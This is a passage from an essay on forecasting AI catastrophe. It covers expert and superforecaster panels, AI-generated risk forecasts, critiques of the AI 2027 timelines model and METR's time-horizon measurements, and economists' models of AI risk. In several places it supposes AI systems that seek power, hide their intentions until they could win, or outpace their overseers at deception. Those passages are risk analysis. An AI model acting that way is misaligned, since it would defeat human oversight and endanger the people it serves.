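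| New question | Score | Popular question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | OpenAI's project to align superintelligence succeeds | 0.28% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or assets | 3.55% | A computer passes a strict Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Scientists emulate a brain | 0.23% |
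| Developers must disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Governments restrict computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions with answers by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The popular questions mostly concern AI's abilities, which people find interesting in themselves, but the superforecasters learned more from questions about concrete harms. The experts also valued questions about whether developers had managed to align their systems, so the two groups would be watching for different things.

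Eight people are too few for much precision, and these eight answered quickly and were all relatively skeptical. Their scores record how much they expect to change their minds, which people often misjudge. If an AI makes the news in 2029 by disabling itself and the skeptics find reasons to dismiss it, the question will have been less informative than it seemed. The method's main advantage is that they committed in advance to what would change their minds.

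Two other changes were to repeat the same questions over several years and to publish the reasoning behind the answers. Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to last three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as from 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares repeating the questions to the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. A central bank can learn from changes in those forecasts even though a single estimate may be poor.

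The panel hasn't existed long enough to test this. It first repeated one of its original questions in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If forecasters always underestimate the pace of AI progress by a similar amount, changes in their forecasts could still be useful even though the forecasts themselves are wrong, just as a scale that reads two kilos light still shows whether someone has gained weight.

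Written reasons help readers judge an answer that nobody can score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.7 million words of experts' reasons. It also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A published median does not show either. Outside critics have also had an influence. According to *Introducing LEAP*, titotal published a full account of the error concerning the panel's 23% figure.

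### The 2026 panel

The ninth round of LEAP, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked directly about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The middle row comes from a question without a scenario.

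| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None stated | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five. That is right for the risk by 2050 and by 2100, but the factor is more than twelve for 2030.

Splitting the forecast this way addresses one of the strongest complaints about p(doom), that it mixes a guess about technology with a guess about danger. A reader who thinks the panel underestimates AI progress can keep its estimates of danger and substitute their own probabilities for progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 70% chance and slow progress 30% would get a risk of 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6% by 2100. If those were the only two possibilities, and the panel's medians could be treated as one person's beliefs, its own 5% would imply a 37.5% chance of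 rapid progress.

The table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Rapid progress might be more likely where companies are careless and governments are weak, and those conditions would be dangerous whatever the pace of progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of an election. A party may be more likely to win when the economy is already failing, so a forecast that the economy will be bad if the party wins is weak evidence about the effect of voting for it. Also, only one of the table's scenarios can happen, so nobody will ever be able to score the forecasts for the other.

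The experts also saw dangers other than AI. Their median probability for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, assuming rapid AI progress. The institute divided each expert's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk, and the median ratio was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Some panelists wrote that AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others considered the dangers that don't involve AI substantial. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

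Smaller disasters seemed likely to most of the panel. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by 2031. They most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

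A different group of 272 experts sounded far more alarmed in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under current trends. The risks certainly aren't independent, but if those 18 were, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. "Catastrophic" in this study could mean over $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy or privacy. Even so, the 85% figure is hard to reconcile with a 15% chance of an event that requires only 50 deaths.

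The panel also forecast losses from cybercrime, which people can check fairly soon. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, and expected them to reach $46 billion or $70 billion, respectively, by 2031. With rapid progress, the experts gave a 25% chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

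Even a precise forecasting question can fail to capture what it was meant to measure. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because the models were already on the market, so a forecaster who had predicted it exactly would have received no credit.

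### Forecasts by AI systems

On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that four leading AI models forecast each outcome, and the published figure is the median of their forecasts. The models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) adds that the models search the web themselves, submit reasons and sources, and repeat the process every week.

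At launch, the four models' overall forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than double those of the LEAP experts. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. Harford gives less than 5% for that year, a figure that may come from a different week's forecast. Each model also forecast how capable the best AI system would be six months later. When the models assumed capability at the top quarter of their own forecast ranges, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.7%.

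The argument for trusting these numbers is that AI systems have become good forecasters. In July 2026, one matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters on Metaculus, but by too small a margin to be meaningful. Four of the professionals did beat every individual AI.

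That record covers ordinary questions, and Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Like human forecasters, they have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which Alexander counts as another underestimate.

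A median of four models also contains less independent judgment than it seems to, because all four come from OpenAI and Anthropic and can read the same p(doom) figures online, as human participants can. AIRO's clear practical advantage is that AI systems can answer hundreds of related questions every week without tiring, so researchers can check whether the answers are consistent and how they change with the news.

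### Can small harms tell us about large ones?

AIRO's questions cover harms of many sizes. Harford considers this an advantage because people can observe small losses, which may be evidence about large ones. But a record of small harms can help only if large harms come about in a similar way.

The experts' answers suggest that they don't expect this. A LEAP catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the 50 deaths that count as a major harm event. Yet the median expert gives a major harm event a 62% chance by 2050 and a catastrophe a 2% chance. If we treat the two answers as points on one curve, each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by less than 2. On the curve used earlier to illustrate Taleb's argument, where the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.2, each tenfold increase divides it by about 16. So people who give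 a catastrophe a 2% chance must be thinking of something other than an unusually large accident.

In 2022, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI about eight times lower than experts did, but in 2026 they gave a higher probability of a major harm event than experts did. Confirming that AI causes accidents would not, by itself, make the two groups' forecasts converge.

Small harms can still test some theories quickly. Suppose one theory predicts a events a year and another predicts b. After t years with k events, the evidence favors the first theory by

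(a / b)^k × e^((b − a)t)

If a skeptic predicts one AI disaster a year, a pessimist predicts five, and three happen in three years, that outcome is about 1,300 times as likely under the skeptic's forecast, assuming a Poisson model. Three years would be enough to discredit a pessimist who expected disasters to become common and then grow into a catastrophe. But a pessimist who thinks that a capable AI system would behave well until it could win might also predict one disaster a year, and the same three years would not change that pessimist's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

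The size of a loss can also mislead. AIRO equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion of damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, 50 deaths equal $110 million, so the $100 billion in LEAP's definition of a major harm event is about 900 times as severe. A software failure that shut down payments for a week could meet the definition while providing little evidence about AI systems that kill people.

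A deadly accident might show that AI is more dangerous than we thought, but it might also frighten governments into controlling AI, which would lower the risk of a larger accident. The highest-scoring question from the conditional trees accounts for this because it is about large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. How governments and companies behave after an accident may be more informative than the number of victims.

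Small harms are a reasonable guide to dangers that occur at every scale, such as cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, but a poor guide to a sudden loss of control. Better indicators of that danger are things AI systems do before anyone gets hurt. For example, METR tests whether systems can copy themselves, and one conditional-tree question is whether developers will have to spend over $5 million to disable a power-seeking system.

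Researchers have begun to connect such tests to forecasts of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalists estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts expected this risk to rise substantially if AI systems passed certain tests of biological skill. Anyone can check whether a system has passed, but forecasters still have to judge how much a pass should raise their estimates.

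## Do the trend models behind short timelines hold up?

The LEAP panel's answers show how much a forecast of catastrophe depends on a forecast of AI progress. If AI that outperforms people at everything had a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived, then a 50% chance of it arriving within ten years would put p(doom) for the decade at about 10%, while a 5% chance would put it at about 1%. The arrival date also matters for policy, because an earlier one gives researchers less time to learn how to control such systems and governments less time to agree on rules.

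Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 left out evidence about how fast AI was improving. Trend models start from that evidence, usually METR's measurements of time horizons. The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027.

### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and governments' choices determine whether it then kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. In one of the story's five research appendices, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

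The simpler of their two methods extends the time horizon. It uses the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, which is shorter than the usual 50% horizon. The main inputs were:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (80% interval: 2.5 to 9 months) |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) or 10 years (Lifland) |

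The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to an exponential curve, on which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave the rest to slower growth. The simulation then moved every date earlier to allow for AI speeding up AI research, a feedback that economists have also tried to estimate. It repeated the calculation many times with different random inputs to produce a range of dates.

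The authors preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds time for the remaining obstacles, such as working on larger pieces of software.

"AI 2027" presented 2027 as a plausible year for superhuman coders, but its story did not follow any author's median forecast. When Eli Lifland revised the timelines model in June 2025, his medians for its two methods moved about two years later, to 2029 and 2030.

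### A curve that reaches infinity

The physicist titotal published a long critique of the appendix in June 2025. His central objection was to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes 10% less, the time needed for all future doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + 0.729T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. The starting horizon doesn't appear in this calculation, so it has no effect on the date.

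If H₀ is the starting horizon and α is the fraction by which each doubling shortens, the horizon after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(−k), where k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α)

For α = 0.1, k is about 6.6. The table shows how many months this curve takes to reach each forecaster's threshold. It leaves out the speed-up from AI research and counts a month of work as 160 hours.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
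|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 44.6 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 44.8 |

Lowering the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, a 60-billion-fold reduction, delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years on the exponential curve but by at most 15 months on the superexponential curve. When a Reddit user ran the forecast's simulation with the 15-nanosecond start, superhuman coders were still most likely to arrive in mid-2026. The formula also stops making sense after the date when the horizon becomes infinite. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

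Titotal accepts that a curve that eventually fails can still be a good approximation for a few years. But the predicted date depends almost entirely on T and α. Across the model's interval for T, the point at which the curve becomes infinite ranges from 25 to 90 months away. Raising α from 10% to 15% moves that point from 45 months to 30.

### The other objections

The original model fixed α at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes in every simulation, even though α is important and METR's horizon estimates have wide error bars. It varied the doubling time, which produced a range of forecast dates, but that range left out much of the uncertainty.

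titotal then ran the model backward. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. Once he included the research speed-up, the central superexponential curve did not match the past time horizons. Even the "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially, because the model applied the speed-up to that one too.

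The authors had published a graph of a superexponential curve that fit the data closely, but the curve did not come from the model. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The graph also left out METR's two earliest data points and showed the latest one at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland later agreed that the graph did not represent the model.

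The second method had a similar problem. The appendix fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, using a guess at where the curve would level off, to predict when AI would match the best humans. The simulation never used that prediction. The forecasters entered their own dates instead, which Lifland said the curve had "informed".

To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two curves to the time horizons, each with three adjustable parameters. Both fitted about equally well, but for 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. METR's series had only eleven points at the time, while the first method had about nine parameters and the second had more. With so few points, the choice of curve has to depend on an argument about how AI develops, and titotal thought the authors' arguments were weak.

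One argument for short timelines was that companies were releasing new systems sooner after training them. But if they took longer to release older systems, real progress was slower than the release dates suggest, which supports longer timelines. A better argument was that a person who can do a year-long project needs few new skills for a two-year one. titotal doubted this, partly because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

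### The replies

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, promised to correct most of the mistakes and paid him a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and called their forecast the best available. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their median date, but Lifland later conceded that it might.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a long defense of the forecasts, *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He agreed that nearly every parameter should have been uncertain, but pointed out that this makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. He also agreed that the argument about release dates supported the opposite conclusion from the one intended.

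He conceded that the model breaks on the 15-nanosecond test. But he argued that it was meant to start from the present, when AI is just becoming useful to researchers, and that nobody would expect such a speed-up from a system limited to nanosecond tasks. This is a fair reply to the test, but the same flaw appears at the real starting point. In the table above, Lifland's threshold for what a superhuman coder must be able to do is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet it adds only eight months on the superexponential curve.

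Mowshowitz mainly objected to titotal's standard of proof. titotal wanted a model to have either strong theoretical support or a good record against existing data before anyone based decisions on it. Mowshowitz replied that people have to make the decisions anyway, and that most other predictions about AI would do much worse under the same scrutiny. The economist Tyler Cowen had cited the critique as a reason to put such work through peer review, but Mowshowitz thought the critique had already served as successful peer review.

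Governments and researchers have to plan around some date, and refusing to model it leaves them with an unexamined guess. That is a reason to make the best estimate possible, but it doesn't justify presenting the estimate as the output of a simulation when a few judgments determined most of it. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on this model, though not to rough models in general, and advised them to choose plans that would work under many different timelines.

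### The later models

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms in the June 2025 revision. He made α uncertain, agreed to drop the argument about release dates and tested how much the results depended on the main assumptions. But he also raised to about 90% the chance that growth would eventually become superexponential, often after a delay, for reasons he had not yet explained. The medians moved to 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

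The group later built the AI Futures Model, which simulates how automation changes the pace of research and uses ranges instead of fixed values for its parameters. An early test came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

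They responded by moving their dates earlier. All of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

To get the new dates, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027. This is a legitimate use of Bayes' theorem if the model is sound and something unlikely happened. But such a large surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong, and if it is, the few simulated futures that moved this fast are a poor basis for predicting what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

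They also published simpler extrapolations, with dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. This is an improvement on 2025 because readers can see how much the answer depends on the method. But the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic or people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

Outsiders can't check the estimate that prompted the change. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration was only 1.3-fold and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold.

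### How METR measures a time horizon

The AI Futures Project called METR's time-horizon benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. To produce it, METR has people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length, t, is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For each AI system, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

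P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one-half when t equals h. The number β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours and β about 0.6. With these values, the formula gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 80% on a task of about 70 minutes and 20% on a 120-hour task.

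A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. Nor does the horizon mean that a system can do half of everyone's 12-hour jobs. The 50% success rate is an average, and results vary a lot between tasks. On tasks close to the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the system always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

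METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

### The choice of tasks and people

Critics have questioned how well METR's tasks represent real work. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original set had very few tasks lasting one to four hours, many of them cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore lengthen its system's measured horizon by training it on such contests. METR later enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but a few tasks can still change a result substantially. When METR excluded its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of five research engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained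 on them.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR scored each one on 16 kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. METR acknowledges this and has found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

METR recruits the people it times mainly through its staff's professional networks, and they have about five years of relevant experience on average. Because they know little about the particular project, they take longer than someone who knows the code, and a 2-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire. But METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes difficult tasks look shorter, since people who would have needed much longer often give up. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times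 and used an expert's estimate.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (late November 2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler tested how much these choices matter and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

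If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, so the slope of the line stays the same and the forecast dates barely change. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which shifts the dates by about four months if horizons double every 3.6 months. Errors that depend on the length of the task are more serious. If METR gave its harder tasks to its best people, for example, those tasks would look too short, and the measured trend would be slower than the true one. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

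### Few long tasks and wide error bars

Estimates of the horizons have become less certain as AI systems have improved, because none of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that measurements with those tasks were unreliable above 16 hours.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested several other reasonable ways to analyze the data. Most of them shortened the time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6.

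| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only unpublished tasks | down 40% |
| Fit other reasonable curves | down by up to 35% |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | down by about 25–40% |
| Count every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | down 10–15% |

METR had also just fixed a mistake in its own fitting method, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

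Failing easy tasks can lengthen the time horizon that the logistic curve gives a system. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR fits the curve with a version of the log score, which heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. Occasional failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the curve, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks, and the data include too few of those tasks to correct it.

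All of these changes stay within the published confidence interval, which mostly reflects uncertainty about which tasks are in the set. That interval runs from 5.3 hours to 66, which is about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the recent pace, so even the full range has a limited effect on forecast dates. A forecast of when horizons will reach ten years depends more on whether the doubling time stays the same.

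### Will the line stay straight?

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared this with the time people needed. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

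Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 measures they used. They don't dispute that growth has been exponential, and their separate estimates of each system's overall ability closely matched METR's trend. But they warn that a 1,000-hour task may not be harder than a 100-hour task by the same amount that a 10-hour task is harder than a 1-hour one. The AI 2027 thresholds of 1.5 months and ten years are far longer than any task METR had used.

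Other critics expected growth to level off. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. The curve fitted the data far better than METR's exponential when errors are measured in minutes. But that measure gives most of the weight to the few systems with the longest horizons, and the S-curve has an extra parameter, which gives it more freedom to fit the data.

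An S-curve of this kind is at half its maximum when it is steepest. The best systems in mid-2025 had horizons of under two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly four. Ge and colleagues' data stopped just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which had already reached about five hours when they published. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 followed within days. Ge and colleagues did say they weren't making a forecast and only wanted to show that the exponential was fragile. Their example also shows that an S-curve is fragile when the data don't yet show a slowdown, which is why METR had declined to fit one.

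Some critics think METR understates progress. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that AI should be compared with people's actual reliability, because people also fail more often on long tasks. Horizons measured this way grow faster than METR's and fit a superexponential curve better. This supports the idea that growth is accelerating, but not AI 2027's specific figure of 10%.

### What had happened by December 2026

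METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public systems reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Growth from there to 27 hours is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This roughly agrees with METR's figure, though the tasks changed in between.

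The update's title also says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks cost more to create and to have people attempt, and many important kinds of work have no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR tried AI systems on some of this work, its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the systems were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had already cautioned that the acceleration since 2024 might be limited to fields such as programming and mathematics, where companies can train AI systems on problems with checkable answers.

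Predictions that the trend would slow have been wrong so far. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026 when horizons were growing about tenfold a year, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Horizons now double every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. METR's own extrapolation from March 2025, that AI would handle many month-long software tasks within five years, now looks too cautious. Horizons would grow from 27 hours to a working month of 160 hours in nine months at the current pace, or in 18 months if the doubling time returned to seven months.

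A simple extrapolation with wide error bars did well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median prediction that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between about 15 and 40 hours. Cotra extended the long-run trend and adjusted it upward a little because recent progress had been faster. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, Cotra called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original median, although METR measured it on different tasks.

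How well AI 2027 has held up depends on the measure. A curve its authors had published put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5, released that August, managed only 25 minutes. They also noted that AI systems were scoring about 75% on a standard coding test, when the scenario required 85% by the end of the month. By titotal's calculation, the model's central superexponential curve, including the research speed-up, reached a horizon of 1.5 months by mid-2026. METR's figure of 27 hours in November is about a ninth of that, and it is for 50% reliability rather than 80%. This counts heavily against that curve, which AI 2027 had given a 40% chance.

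Without the research speed-up, the same inputs gave a much more accurate forecast. Ten months after April 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and the superexponential version gives 78 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 70 minutes. The two curves were still too close together to tell from the data which fits better.

AI 2027 may have been too cautious about the pace of research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR's estimates are right, AI's speed-up of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made the same comparison and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from being able to fully drive its own improvement, though the estimates might be wrong or progress might hit a bottleneck.

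In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Naam compares the companies' internal 80% horizons with the horizons that forecasts imply. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the original AI 2027 scenario's figure was more than 110 times both. If real work lagged behind tests by a constant factor of 33, it would be about five doublings, or 18 months, behind. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. If it keeps growing, dates based on METR's trend will be wrong by years, though four months is a short period to extrapolate from.

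The original AI 2027 model was unsound in the ways that titotal described, and would still be unsound even if superhuman coders arrived early. The forecast that they might well arrive by 2027 can't be scored for another year, but it looks more plausible now than it did to most critics in 2025. The authors' present confidence has little to do with the model, however. They moved their dates in November because of METR's report on Anthropic, which described a speed-up that was very unlikely in their own simulations.

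## What have economists asked these arguments to show?

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen said on a podcast that he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world. As far as he could tell, nobody had built one in twenty years of serious discussion. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes his comparison with climate change and COVID, where skeptics can examine a model's assumptions and test it against data. Cowen wanted people who warned about AI to offer such a model and to submit their work to journals.

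Economists have since built several models of AI risk. They have also asked whether the history of economic growth supports the idea of a runaway economy, and whether investors behave as if they expect one.

### What Cowen wanted in a model

Cowen criticized, among others, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who argued that natural selection would favor AI systems over humans and put p(doom) above 80%. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen complained that Hendrycks had made a Darwinian argument without a model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many. He wanted any such model to include two things. First, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so at least at first AI should evolve to please us. Second, people can reward AI systems for good results, as they do with employees, and in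 standard theory rewarding results can get the best possible work from an agent that doesn't mind risk.

Both points are less reassuring than they sound. An AI system waiting for a chance to take power would also try to please people. The standard result about contracts requires the agent to bear the losses from failure, but nobody could collect damages from a machine that had disempowered its employer. Still, Cowen's two assumptions were clear enough for critics to see where they might fail, which is the main benefit of writing a model down.

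One reader sent Cowen a preliminary model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The reader said Cowen agreed that it was interesting but not evidence. Another reader thought any mathematics would be a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows what AGI would want. But the lack of a model doesn't show that the risk is low. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that because the future of AI is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

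### The models that followed

Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supplied a model close to what Cowen had asked for. In the model, firms use AI to produce both goods and more AI, and some machines distort production in favor of making machines like themselves. If people can't perfectly observe what each machine does, these machines make any efficient arrangement unstable, and the only stable outcome of competition leaves people with catastrophically little to consume.

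In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen welcomed a draft as "finally" a model of some of these claims, then suggested changes that might reverse its result. The draft assumed constant returns to scale, but rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. As he read it, people's only defense was to destroy a bad machine when they found one, and he thought they should also be able to offer machines contracts.

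The economist Charles Jones asked a different question, which is how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version of the model in Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, society uses AI for T years and then stops. Consumption starts at c₀ and grows at a rate g while AI is in use, and each year brings a risk δ of extinction. The aim is to choose T to maximize

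e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

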